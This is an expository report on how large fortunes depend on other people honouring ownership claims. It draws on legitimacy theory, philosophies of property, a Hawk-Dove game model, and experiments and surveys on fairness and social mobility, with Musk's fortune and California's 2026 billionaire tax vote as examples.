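# Why concentrated wealth depends on public acceptance, when that acceptance is withdrawn, and what advanced AI would change

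## What concentrated economic power needs from other people

An economic elite is a small group that owns or controls a large share of productive assets, such as companies, land and equipment. This gives its members concentrated economic power, meaning that a few people can make decisions about work, prices or politics that affect many others. Their ownership is a legal claim, which has value only while other people honour it. Sociologists, political theorists and economists have therefore asked why people who own little go along with a system in which a few own a great deal, and what happens when they stop.

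### One fortune and the people it depends on

The largest fortune on record belongs to Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and satellite company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Bloomberg's index of billionaires put it at $902 billion on 3 December 2026, nearly double the figure of a year earlier, according to TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). Musk holds very little of it as cash. Lautier's *Fortune d'Elon Musk* lists 48.4 per cent of SpaceX (including restricted shares and options), some 700 million Tesla shares and stakes in two smaller companies. He avoids large sales because they would reduce his voting power, and when he needs cash he borrows against his shares.

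The fortune rises and falls with what other people will pay for those shares. It passed $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX began trading on the stock exchange, and fell to $957 billion by 24 June. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reported it above $1 trillion again in October, and in November it was about $815 billion. Past earnings do not explain a fortune this large. SpaceX took in $18.7 billion in 2025 and lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported from the company's prospectus. Investors on the first day of trading valued the company at more than $2 trillion, over a hundred times its yearly revenue. Most of the fortune therefore rests on shareholders' expectations about the future, which will be met only if a great many people act as shareholders expect.

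Elon Musk's control of SpaceX depends partly on people who keep records. The company is a Texas corporation with two classes of voting shares, which carry one vote and ten votes each. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the ten-vote shares let Musk control the outcome of shareholder votes. This works because registrars keep the list of holders, the company's officers count the votes as the charter prescribes, and judges would order them to do so if they refused. SpaceX also needs engineers and technicians to turn up and work with some care, and customers to keep buying. Semafor singled out the United States government as a very important customer. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) noted that companies with large government business routinely warn investors that officials may cancel contracts or decline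 to renew them, and that SpaceX's filing contained many such warnings. Police and courts also have to take the owner's side if somebody occupies a launch site or copies a design.

Finally, the owners of the largest fortunes need voters to leave the rules alone, and they know that voters sometimes change them. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, about 200 people. Fifty-two per cent of voters rejected it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, an Associated Press report. Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote. In the same season, voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's voters raised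 rates on high incomes.

### How much wealth sits at the top

Musk's fortune is an extreme case of a common pattern. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of its *World Inequality Report 2026*, which draws on the work of more than 200 scholars, estimates that the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent. The top 1 per cent own 18 times as much as the poorer half, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *World Inequality Report 2026*, a digest of the same report. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half, and their share of all wealth has risen from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to over 6 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) put average wealth per person at almost €1 billion in this top group and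 about €6,500 in the poorer half, a ratio of roughly 150,000 to one.

Forbes magazine instead estimates the net worth of named individuals and adds up the estimates. Its 2026 list has 3,428 billionaires worth a total of $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion in 2025, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* (2026). Forbes used share prices and exchange rates from 1 March 2026, as the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) noted, so the total reflects one day's market. Another count, by the research firm Altrata, found fewer than 3,800 billionaires with $15.1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. Two careful counts of the same group in the same year differ by $5 trillion, so any single total is best treated as approximate. The three-decade rise in the World Inequality Lab's wealth shares is better evidence of concentration than a one-year jump in a rich list.

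All these figures measure the market value of what people own, which is not a direct measure of their power and can overstate or understate it. Musk owned a little under half of SpaceX by Lautier's count, but he held 85 per cent of the votes when the company filed its prospectus. A retired couple's pension savings also count as wealth, but give them no say over anyone's wages.

### Rightful, and regarded as rightful

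People often confuse two meanings of "legitimacy", because the word can refer to whether anyone ought to own $902 billion or to whether the people who make such a fortune possible think its owner is entitled to it. The second is a question of fact, and a person can answer it without settling the first, which is moral. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) separated three professional uses of the word. Lawyers call power legitimate when its holder acquired it and uses it according to law. Moral philosophers call it legitimate when principles that any rational person would accept can justify it. Social scientists want to explain behaviour, so they look at the standards of the particular society. Beetham gives the example of the Iranian leader Ayatollah Khomeini. An observer who thinks all religious belief is unfounded still has to understand why Khomeini's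 authority was legitimate in Iran. Similarly, a socialist and a libertarian could agree on how legitimate large fortunes are in Texas while disagreeing about whether they are just.

The social-scientific use of "legitimacy" goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he held that every true relation of command includes "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", whether people submit from ulterior motives or from real acceptance. He added that ruling many people normally requires a staff who can be relied on to carry out orders, which applies to a company's managers as much as to a king's officials. In his essay *Die drei reinen Typen der legitimen Herrschaft* (1922), Weber listed calculated self-interest, dull habit and personal affection as motives for obeying. He thought that rule based on these alone would be fairly unstable.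 A belief that the ruler has a right to command usually makes it more stable, and weakening that belief tends to have large consequences. *Political Legitimacy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes Weber as saying that people may hold this belief because an order is old, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust the order's legality.

Weber asserted the special importance of belief more than he demonstrated it. *Die Motive des Gehorsams bei Max Weber*, a reconstruction of his list of motives, finds the list apparently incoherent and notes that this also calls the stabilising role of belief into question. Beetham objected instead to Weber's definition of legitimacy, which he thought had been "an almost unqualified disaster" for later research, because if legitimacy is simply belief in legitimacy, the powerful can seemingly manufacture it with good publicity.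 That view implies that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations. It also leaves researchers with nothing to observe until people are already protesting.

Beetham argued instead that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, and that this can cease to be true before anyone notices. He used the British electoral system as an example. Voters had long believed that elections should produce a representative parliament. That belief didn't change, but the system became less legitimate as its rules produced results further and further from the votes cast.

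Beetham grants that Weber's defenders can reply that beliefs have grounds, and that a good Weberian would study those grounds. He goes too far when he says that asking people whether they believe in a system becomes redundant. Someone has to establish which beliefs a society shares, and what people believe about billionaires is far from obvious without asking them. This report therefore uses "legitimacy" in its plain sense, the degree to which people regard an arrangement as rightful, and uses Beetham's three tests to help explain why they regard it that way and where they are likely to stop doing so.

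### Beetham's tests applied to a fortune

Beetham wrote mainly about states, but he meant his three tests of legitimacy to also cover class and other relations of power. He proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, that beliefs shared by the dominant and the subordinate justify those rules, and that the subordinate have given evidence of consent. Power can meet each test to a greater or lesser degree, and there is a different kind of failure for each.

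Most large fortunes do best on conformity to rules. A founder who holds registered shares in a lawfully formed company has good title to them. Beetham called a breach of the rules "illegitimacy", and thought that acquiring power unlawfully usually does more damage than exercising it unlawfully. That seems right for wealth. Fraud taints the whole of a fortune built on it, whereas a company that breaks a safety regulation pays a fine and its shareholders keep their shares. But owners can pay to shape the rules by which others judge them. The committee that fought California's tax and backed the ban on future ones raised more than $333 million, and opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by ten to one. When owners have helped write a law, their compliance with it is weaker evidence that anyone else thinks it fair.

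Beetham's second test is whether people's beliefs justify the rules of power. Power should come from a source they accept, the rules should give it to people with suitable qualities, and it should serve a general interest. The usual justifications for a fortune are that the owner founded or bought the business, that skill and risk earned the reward, and that the public gets jobs and useful products. Rules that fail this test have a "legitimacy deficit", a gap between the rules and the beliefs that are supposed to support them. Taxation is a plausible place to look for one. The World Inequality Lab finds that effective income tax rates rise through most of the population, then fall sharply for billionaires and people with more than $100 million. In a society where most people think the rich should pay at least the same rate as everyone else, this pattern creates the kind of gap Beetham saw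 in British elections, and it can last for years before a campaign draws attention to it.

Consent is the hardest test to apply to economic power. Beetham counted actions such as signing a contract with a more powerful party, swearing allegiance or voting as consent, whatever the motive, because they create obligations and the powerful can cite them afterwards. Owners regularly receive this kind of consent from employees who sign contracts. They also receive it from investors, such as those who bought SpaceX's one-vote shares after receiving a document which stated that one man would control the company. But each of these people agreed to only one transaction. No ordinary contract expresses consent to a whole fortune or the political influence that comes with it, in the way that an election, however imperfect, lets citizens judge a government as a whole. The California vote is about as near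 as a modern electorate has come to giving or refusing that broader consent, and close to half of voters supported the tax.

Beetham calls the third failure "delegitimation", the open withdrawal of consent. He observed that rulers most need the consent of their most significant subordinates. For an owner, these are probably lenders, specialist staff, large customers and officials, who may not be the people angriest about inequality.

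### Approval, resignation and fear

Acceptance is behaviour that keeps an arrangement going, whether or not the person approves of it. Two technicians may work the same shift even if one thinks the company's owner deserves every dollar and the other thinks the owner is a thief, so it is often wrong to infer approval from behaviour.

Organisers of the campaign against the California tax understood that voters had little sympathy for the state's richest residents, according to internal documents obtained by the New York Times and described in Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* (2026). They kept the billionaires out of view and filled their advertisements with emergency workers and local organisations. Opponents argued that the rich would leave and take their tax payments with them, and the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, called the measure a bad financial deal. A voter who disliked billionaires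 could still believe these arguments and vote no. The result therefore shows that a narrow majority accepted concentrated wealth, but it is little guide to how many of them approved of it.

Approval and resigned acceptance end under different conditions. Approval lasts as long as people believe a fortune is justified. It can survive hard times, but it may end if people discover that the fortune came from fraud or favours, or if their views of what anyone can deserve slowly change. Such discoveries do not affect resigned acceptance, because resigned people already think the arrangement is unfair and accept it only because they see no better option. Their acceptance ends when they see a credible alternative, such as another employer, a party that might win, or perhaps a tax that billionaires could not escape by moving to Nevada, as the Google co-founder Sergey Brin did before the date that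 would have made him liable.

Fear of punishment depends on believing that other people are willing to carry it out, and that belief can vanish in days. Beetham gave the example of Eastern Europe, where communist governments had lost their legitimacy and relied on the threat of Soviet invasion. Once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene, those governments had nothing else to keep them in power. Beetham also noted that a teacher whose pupils see no value in education spends the lesson keeping order and teaches little. Similarly, it is easier to force people to come to work than to force them to do good engineering.

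Beetham's cases of collapse were states with armies, but few private owners command any force beyond security guards. They rely on police, judges and officials who answer to a government, so fear protects a fortune only while that government is willing to use force on the owner's behalf. This makes owners more exposed than a dictator in one respect, because they don't control the force that protects them. They are safer in another, because the public usually directs its anger at politicians first.

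### Five supports

A fortune ends when enough people stop cooperating, as theorists who treat all power as a matter of obedience would say, but people cooperate for several reasons, and an owner who loses one can rely on the others. The first is recognised ownership, the shared convention that strangers treat an entry in a register as binding. The second is the belief, among enough people, that the owner deserves what the register shows. Where too few people believe this, owners and governments can make concessions, giving up part of the wealth in wages, taxes or public services to keep the rest. People who are neither convinced nor bought off still cooperate if they have no alternative. Enforcement deals with those who refuse anyway, and it too depends on people, such as those who serve eviction notices.

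## Ownership as a claim that others must honour

Ownership is a claim against other people, although people often picture it as a bond between a person and a thing. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone defined it as the "sole and despotic dominion" that a man claims over external things, excluding the right of "any other individual in the universe" (quoted in Waldron, 2020, *Notes to Property and Ownership*). A castaway alone on an island can use everything on it, but it makes no difference whether he owns any of it, because there is nobody to keep out. Anywhere else, an owner needs a great many people to leave his things alone, and philosophers disagree about why they do.

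### A rule that each person keeps because others do

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic answer around 1740 in *Of the origin of justice and property*. He distinguished three kinds of goods that people enjoy: the satisfactions of the mind, the advantages of the body, and possessions. Nobody can take the first, and an attacker who destroys the second gains nothing he can use. But another person can carry off possessions undamaged, and there are never enough of them to go round. Goodwill doesn't solve this problem, because most people are generous mainly to their families and friends, which can make them more grasping towards strangers.

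Hume argued that people restrain their greed out of self-interest. Each person sees that he will end up with more if possessions are secure than in a free-for-all, so he leaves his neighbour's goods alone, provided that the neighbour does the same. Hume compared the neighbours to two men who row a boat together by a shared understanding, without exchanging promises. The rule takes hold slowly, as people suffer from breaches of it and come to expect restraint from one another. Hume thought that languages developed in the same way, as did the use of gold and silver as money.

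On this account, a person has reason to respect property if others respect it too and if the arrangement serves him better than having none. Both conditions hold for Hume's imagined neighbours, who all have something to lose, but the second is less clear for people who own almost nothing. Hume still opposed equalising property. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that differences in skill and industry would soon undo any equal division, and that preventing this would take constant and oppressive supervision. He also recognised that his argument depended on scarcity, and thought property would be pointless if everything were as plentiful as air. A highly automated economy might approach that condition for some goods but not for others.

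### Facts that exist because people recognise them

The American philosopher John Searle thought that Hume had left out the most important part of property, the right itself. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, used the term "status function" for something that an object or person can do only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-dollar bill buys lunch only because people accept it as money. Status functions usually follow a rule that X counts as Y in context C, as when a piece of paper with the right markings counts as money in the United States. Ownership also depends on people accepting a status. A status brings rights and duties, and Searle argued that people who recognise a duty have a reason to act on it whatever they want.

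Searle rejected Hume's account of property. Hume's rowers coordinate their strokes without creating an institution. A promise binds the person who made it even if most other people break theirs, unlike the convention of driving on the right, which people follow because everybody else does. If people respected property only because it was to everyone's advantage, he asked, what would happen when it no longer was? He pointed out that very unjust distributions exist everywhere and people still recognise the owners' rights. He also doubted that property usually begins as a spontaneous rule of first come, first served. The closest American example was the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave 160 acres to settlers who lived on the land and farmed it for five years. But federal law created and enforced that rule, and families cheated by claiming adjoining plots. Before that, Searle added, white settlers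 had simply stolen land from Native Americans.

*A Humean Social Ontology* (2018) defends Hume's account, arguing that it can explain institutions without relying on "we-intentions", a disputed kind of mental state in which people intend something as a group. Hume's and Searle's accounts also fit together better than Searle allowed. Hume explains why people might start to leave each other's goods alone, and Searle explains why they carry on without working out each time whether they benefit. Most people who walk past an unlocked car leave it alone because they see it as somebody else's, without weighing the gains from stealing it against the risks.

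Searle argued in *Human Social Reality and Language* that institutional facts, such as ownership, last only while people keep treating them as facts in how they talk and act, which is why the Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to say "comrade" and drop the old forms of address. But he thought that statuses work best when people take them for granted. His book *Making the Social World* (2010) also counts grudging acknowledgement as acceptance, including from people who feel helpless to change anything. People who think an owner should have much less can therefore still give his claim all the recognition it needs.

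### Rights that come before any convention

Hume and Searle both hold that property depends on what people do. *Ownership and Convention* (2022) describes a rival view, named after the English philosopher John Locke, that at least some property rights exist even in a state of nature, before any agreement. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that people own their labour and so come to own the unowned things they mix it with, such as land they clear and plant, as long as they leave enough and as good for others. *Property and non-ideal theory* (Lovett, 2023) contrasts historical theories like this one with institutional theories, which hold that ownership depends on a society's rules.

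These views differ on whether people may withdraw their recognition. If Locke is right, a majority that stops recognising a rightful owner wrongs him, and he keeps his right. If Hume is right, people have grounds to revise the rules of property once those rules stop serving the common interest. This does not mean that anyone may ignore the rules when it suits him. Hume thought promises were conventions too, and few people conclude from this that they may break a promise whenever they like. Searle's account explains how a status ends, but leaves the question of whether it should end to moral argument.

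Locke's theory justifies owning a farm more easily than owning a very large fortune. He thought that nobody could rightfully take more than he could use before it spoiled, which kept holdings small until people began to use money. Gold doesn't rot, so a person could sell his surplus and keep the proceeds for ever. But gold has its value because people agree to value it, and Locke concluded that by accepting it they had tacitly agreed to unequal possessions. So even the best-known theory of natural property rights bases great inequality on consent, although Locke did not suggest that people could withdraw it.

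Ordinary moral judgement seems nearer to Locke than to Hume. Psychologists distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, such as dress codes, and *Ownership and Convention* notes that people in earlier studies did not treat stealing as conventional. But the researchers in those studies told participants at the outset who owned the stolen thing. The results therefore show that people condemn taking what belongs to someone else, but not how they decide what belongs to whom, which is what most political disputes over fortunes are about. A supporter of California's billionaire tax could believe that theft is always wrong and also that 5 per cent of a vast fortune properly belongs to the public.

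### When it pays to respect a possessor

The Hawk-Dove game offers a simple mathematical test of Hume's claim that respect for possession sustains itself. The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues devised it to study fights between animals, and the economist Robert Sugden later applied it to human property. Two individuals want a prize worth V, and each can fight or give way. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If only one fights, the fighter takes V and the other gets nothing. If both give way, they share the prize.

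Suppose one of the two, chosen at random, already holds the prize, and everyone is a "respecter" who follows the rule "fight if you hold it, give way if you don't". When two respecters meet, they never fight. The holder keeps V and the newcomer gets nothing. Each is the holder half the time, so each earns V/2 on average.

Now add an aggressor, who always fights. Half the time he is the holder, so the respecter gives way and he takes V. The other half of the time he attacks a respecter who fights back, and he can expect (V − C)/2. His average is:

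V/2 + (V − C)/4 = 3V/4 − C/4

This is less than the respecter's V/2 only while C is greater than V.

| Prize V | Cost of losing C | Respecter earns V/2 | Aggressor earns 3V/4 − C/4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Respect is stable |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | Aggression pays |

So a rule that protects small holdings can fail to protect a large one, unless attacking a holding becomes harder or riskier as its value grows.

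In the model, everyone is the holder half the time, which is untrue of large fortunes. Suppose instead that some people are always newcomers. They gain nothing by respecting the rule, but if they fight they can expect (V − C)/2, which is a loss while C exceeds V, so they will go on respecting it. One answer to Searle's question about what happens when mutual advantage disappears is therefore that people may still comply out of fear. Such compliance is fragile. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, mention the biologist Alan Grafen's "desperado effect", in which individuals who consistently lose no longer have any incentive to respect possession. In the model, C is smaller for someone who has little left to lose.

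In the bare model, the reverse rule, in which the holder gives way and the newcomer takes the prize, would be just as stable if everyone followed it, because the same sums would apply with the roles switched. Yet animals almost never follow it. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers on animal contests which found 84 species that followed the ordinary rule and one that followed the reverse. One proposed explanation is that under the reverse rule nobody could keep anything long enough to benefit from it. Another is that holders value a thing more than newcomers do and will fight harder for it.

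### An experiment with fifty tokens

Fabbri and colleagues had 474 participants, mostly university students, play the game for money to see which rule they would settle on. They played in groups of six for 30 rounds, paired at random with another group member each round. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro, and losing a fight cost 100, so respect could be stable.

In some sessions, one player in each pair held the tokens before the contest. Depending on the session, he had received them at random from the computer, found them first in an on-screen treasure hunt, or won them by beating the other player at a dull task of moving sliders. In other sessions nobody held the tokens, and the players differed only in a colour label, red or blue, which they received by luck or through the treasure hunt. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession".

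Possession worked better than a colour for deciding who gave way, though in theory either would do equally well. When players used possession to coordinate, they always favoured the holder, and they coordinated best when the holder had earned the tokens. Newcomers may have yielded more readily to holders who had earned their tokens, or those holders may have defended them more firmly.

The participants had all grown up with property law, so the experiment can't show that they would have invented the rule from nothing. The roles also changed from round to round, so nobody was permanently a newcomer. Other work suggests that the stakes matter. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson had participants forage and fight for food in a virtual world. Those who arrived first were more likely to win where the food came in clusters, but not where it was spread evenly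 and costly fights were rare. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) reports a similar pattern in models of changing social networks. Ownership rules rarely evolved when little was at stake. Ownership prevailed when the stakes were high, but it was no longer a convention, because another rule would not have worked just as well. This counts somewhat against Hume, since it suggests that people may protect valuable things for reasons other than a shared habit of restraint.

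### What the law adds

Almost nobody defends a modern fortune in person. Courts decide who the holder is, and police penalise anyone who ignores the decision. In the game, the state raises C far above what an owner could manage alone. The law may also change behaviour where there is no threat of retaliation. Fabbri et al. (2024) describe an earlier experiment that two of them ran in villages in Benin, in which one player could take money from another who could not respond. Introducing formal property rights reduced taking between people from the same village.

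In the 1920s, two American scholars argued that owners therefore exercise public power. The lawyer and economist Robert Hale, in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), asked why workers accept a factory owner's terms when no law orders them to work there. The law forbids them to take food that belongs to someone else, so they need money. It also forbids them to use other people's machines, so workers who have no machines must get that money from someone who does. An owner can lift the ban on using his property for anyone who does as he asks. Hale concluded that the state lends owners its power to coerce and lets them decide when to use it. He thought that workers also coerce owners, by withholding labour, and that incomes depend largely on which side can apply more pressure.

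In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the philosopher Morris Cohen argued that property law gives large owners a kind of sovereignty. Roman lawyers had separated *dominium*, rule over things, from *imperium*, rule over people. Cohen replied that anyone who controls things other people need also has power over those people. He did not want to abolish property, but he thought owners with such power should have duties to the public.

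A libertarian will object that stopping a thief coerces nobody, because the thief never had a right to the food. This answers Hale only if the owner had a right to the food before the law protected it, which is Locke's claim. Whether property is coercive therefore depends on where property rights come from. But even a Lockean can accept Hale's factual point that owners rely on public officials to enforce their rights.

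Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, showed how much those officials contribute to the value of what people own. In *The Code of Capital* (2019), she argued that land, debts or ideas become capital when lawyers "code" them with a few old devices, including property law, trusts, company law and bankruptcy law. Coding can give a holder priority, so he gets paid before others when there isn't enough for everyone. It can also make his wealth more durable. If a founder puts a patent into a company and then goes bankrupt, his creditors can take his shares, but they generally can't take the patent out and sell it. Other devices make it easier to turn an asset into cash. Courts enforce these privileges against everyone, including people who never agreed to them. Lawyers do most of this work privately, and few claims ever reach a judge. But the claims have value because everybody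 expects a judge would uphold them, and they would lose much of that value if officials were likely to refuse.

### How the rich came to disarm

Earlier owners could not rely on judges in this way. In an essay for The American Interest, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters describes oligarchy as the politics of "wealth defence", the ways the rich protect their property and income from the poor, each other and the state. For most of history they bought weapons, built castles and paid militias, or ruled directly, and the richer they became, the more they had to spend on defence. The modern state turned their individual claims into legal property rights. In return, they gave up their arms and submitted, at least in theory, to the same laws as everyone else. Winters adds that wealthy people re-arm or hire militias again whenever a state fails to protect property.

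A baron had to pay his own soldiers and keep them loyal. An owner without soldiers avoids that expense, but he depends on the government to protect his property, and the government may also want to tax him. Winters argues that the rich in stable democracies therefore now focus mainly on defending their income from taxes, using lawyers, accountants and lobbyists.

His main example is the American income tax. Congress taxed the richest 0.1 per cent in 1894, and the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. After a constitutional amendment in 1913, Congress taxed incomes again, and the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Many of the rich responded by not filing. In 1921, Americans with incomes above $1 million filed returns at a tenth of the 1916 rate. Congress cut their taxes in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and they began to file again.

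Winters calls this a tax strike. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since there was a severe recession in 1921 and wealthy investors could legally move money into tax-exempt bonds. But if he is even partly right, owners had leverage over the state because it depended on them to declare their income.

### Why a share depends on more strangers than a field does

A farmer's ownership of a field depends mostly on his neighbours respecting it, and on a land registry and a court if they quarrel. Without the registry and the court, he could still plough the field and eat what he grew, and his neighbours would probably remember that it was his, but they could also quickly take it from him.

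Unlike land, a share gives its owner nothing physical to use. A company may use buildings and employ staff, but Searle observed that the company itself has no physical reality. It exists because people treat it as existing, and a share in it is a right to votes and to part of whatever the company pays out. The company and these rights depend on other institutional facts, such as bank balances, contracts and the currency that people use to settle them. Because institutional facts come in networks, as Searle pointed out, a failure anywhere in the network can reduce what the share is worth.

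The American retailer Walmart shows how many people such a network can involve. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen's *Wealth and Power* reports that the founder's heirs own just under half of the company, which in 2021 had 11,400 stores and 2.3 million employees in 26 countries. The heirs could not guard all those stores themselves. They receive their income because cashiers put the takings in the till, managers pass the money on, banks credit it to the right accounts, and courts in many countries accept that an American company owns the local shop, often through a chain of other companies. Most of these people have never met the family, and few think of themselves as upholding anyone's fortune.

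Depending on many people also spreads the owner's risk. A cashier who steals costs the heirs almost nothing, and workers who occupy a store gain control of the building but not of any shares. Officials at the centre of the network can do far more damage. When the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian businessmen in 2022, it froze their shares and bank accounts by forbidding banks and other firms to deal with them, and did not need to seize any factories.

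## Beliefs that make large fortunes seem deserved

Beliefs about whether an owner deserves his fortune matter more when somebody proposes to change the rules than when staff carry them out. Bank staff freeze or release his money on instruction, whatever they think of him, but voters, jurors and legislators consider whether he deserves it. If they think he does, he can spend less on lobbying and give less away. Beetham's second test of legitimacy concerns these beliefs.

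### Four justifications and how each can fail

The most familiar defence of a fortune is that its owner earned it through effort and talent. Evidence that he owed it to luck, inheritance, political favours or other people's work would weaken this defence. Effort alone also cannot justify the gap of about 150,000 to one between the very richest and the poorer half of the world, because nobody works 150,000 times as hard. A defender therefore has to argue that a small advantage in skill or judgement can rightly bring an enormous reward.

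Other defenders argue that if millions of people each choose to pay a little for something they want, the seller may become very rich without clearly wronging anyone. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this argument in the 1970s about a basketball star whose fans gladly pay extra to watch him. The argument doesn't require the seller to have worked hard, so evidence that he was lucky doesn't weaken it, but evidence that customers had no other supplier, that he deceived them, or that his business harmed third parties does.

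People who defend large fortunes by appealing to equal opportunity are judging the competition more than the winner. They consider a large fortune fair if anyone could have made it, so evidence that poor children hardly ever get near the top would weaken their case.

People may also accept a fortune as part of an inherited order, because the family has always been rich or because parents may leave their property to their children. This belief doesn't depend on the heir working. It would be weakened more by evidence that his ancestors stole the land, or that a neighbouring country abolished its great estates without harm. Some experiments suggest that people value existing ranks for their own sake. HR Career's *Hierarchy ranked above equality* summarises research in which people disliked inequality but were unwilling to redistribute money if this would make the poorer person richer than the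 other. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a tax that leaves billionaires the richest should meet less resistance than one that changes the order. California's proposed 5 per cent tax would have left nearly all of them at the same rank.

An owner can use several of these defences at once. An heir who didn't build his family's retail chain can still say that his father served customers well and had the right to leave him the shares.

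### Six dollars, earned or won

People who say the rich deserve their money are judging what makes income fair and also guessing how the rich got theirs. An experimenter can separate the two by telling people where the money came from. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) hired 1,334 people online to do small tasks and paired them up for each task. One worker in each pair initially got $6 and the other got nothing. The researchers then recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, representative of their countries in age, gender and region, and had each of these "spectators" decide how to divide the money between one real pair.

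Spectators were randomly split into three groups. The first was told that a lottery had picked the winner. The second was told that the money had gone to the more productive worker. The third was told that a lottery had picked the winner, but that every dollar they gave to the loser would cost the winner two. The table gives the share of spectators who made the two workers' pay equal.

| Source of the inequality | Americans | Norwegians |
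|---|---|---|
| Luck | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Luck, with costly redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |

In both countries, the source of the money affected spectators' choices much more than the cost of redistribution, which had very little effect. The researchers measured inequality on a scale from 0, when both workers got the same, to 1, when one got everything. When productivity rather than luck determined earnings, the inequality that spectators chose rose by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution costly raised it by 0.01 in the United States, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.05 in Norway.

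In an experiment where the more productive of two workers won the whole $6, more than four in five Americans let him keep more than the other worker, although they didn't know whether he had produced slightly more or much more. This matters for large fortunes because markets often give most of the sales to a product that is only slightly better.

Americans and Norwegians differed mainly in what they thought fair, and Americans chose more inequality whether it came from luck or from productivity. The researchers estimated that 29 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Norwegians were "libertarians", who would leave even a lottery winner with everything. "Egalitarians", who would divide the money equally even when one worker had produced more, made up 15 per cent of Americans and 36 per cent of Norwegians. The largest group in both countries, about four in ten, were "meritocrats", who accepted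 inequality that came from productivity but not from luck. Nationality mattered more than politics. On the same scale from 0 to 1, American conservatives chose average inequality of 0.51, other Americans 0.40 and Norwegian conservatives 0.32.

Dividing $6 between strangers is very different from taxing a billionaire, but spectators' choices in the experiment seem to have reflected their political views. Those who chose more inequality were also more likely to say that society should not aim to equalise incomes. The finding about cost is harder to apply to politics. Spectators lost nothing themselves when redistribution wasted money, whereas Californians who believed that a tax would drive billionaires away expected to lose public services or pay more. Opponents' arguments about the cost of the tax may have worked because voters would bear that cost.

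The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017) that people are bothered by unfairness rather than inequality itself, and object to inequality when they take it as a sign of unfairness. In laboratory games, even young children tend to favour equal shares. But when researchers ask adults in many countries to describe the ideal distribution of wealth in their country, people on both the left and the right choose an unequal one.

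The Washington Examiner's *Study finds people are bothered by economic unfairness, not inequality* presented this claim as a study's finding, but the paper by Starmans and her colleagues is a review that draws on other researchers' experiments and has no sample of its own. The review's main claim fits the behaviour of the meritocrats in later published work by Almås and colleagues. It fits the egalitarians less well, since they equalised pay even when one worker had produced more. Starmans and her colleagues could reply that egalitarians think equality is fair, but if any objection to inequality counts as an objection to unfairness, no experiment could show that people mind inequality itself. People who want some inequality may also want far less than there is.

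### Guesses about who can rise

Outside an experiment, people have to guess whether a fortune came from luck or productivity, and their guesses about opportunity are often wrong. *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso, 2018) surveyed more than 12,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Sweden. Respondents estimated how many of 100 children from the poorest fifth of families would end up in each fifth of the income distribution as adults.

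Americans thought that about 12 of the 100 children would reach the richest fifth. The true number, based on tax records, was just under 8. Europeans guessed between 9 and 10 on average, when the true number was about 11. They were also too pessimistic about escaping poverty. The French, for example, thought that 35 of the children would stay in the poorest fifth, when the true number was 29. Within the United States, people were especially optimistic in states where poor children were particularly unlikely to rise.

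Half of the Americans surveyed called their economic system basically fair, compared with 19 per cent of the French and 10 per cent of the Italians. In Sweden, which taxes and spends far more than the United States, the figure was 65 per cent. People can therefore believe their system is fair when it redistributes heavily, and their belief may even depend on that redistribution, although Alesina and colleagues offered this explanation for Sweden only as a conjecture.

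Reaching the richest fifth is also very different from becoming a billionaire. Respondents in both the United States and Europe thought that hard work could lift a poor child into the middle class, but few thought it greatly improved the child's chances of reaching the very top. Belief in the American dream may therefore do more to justify a dentist's income than a billionaire's fortune.

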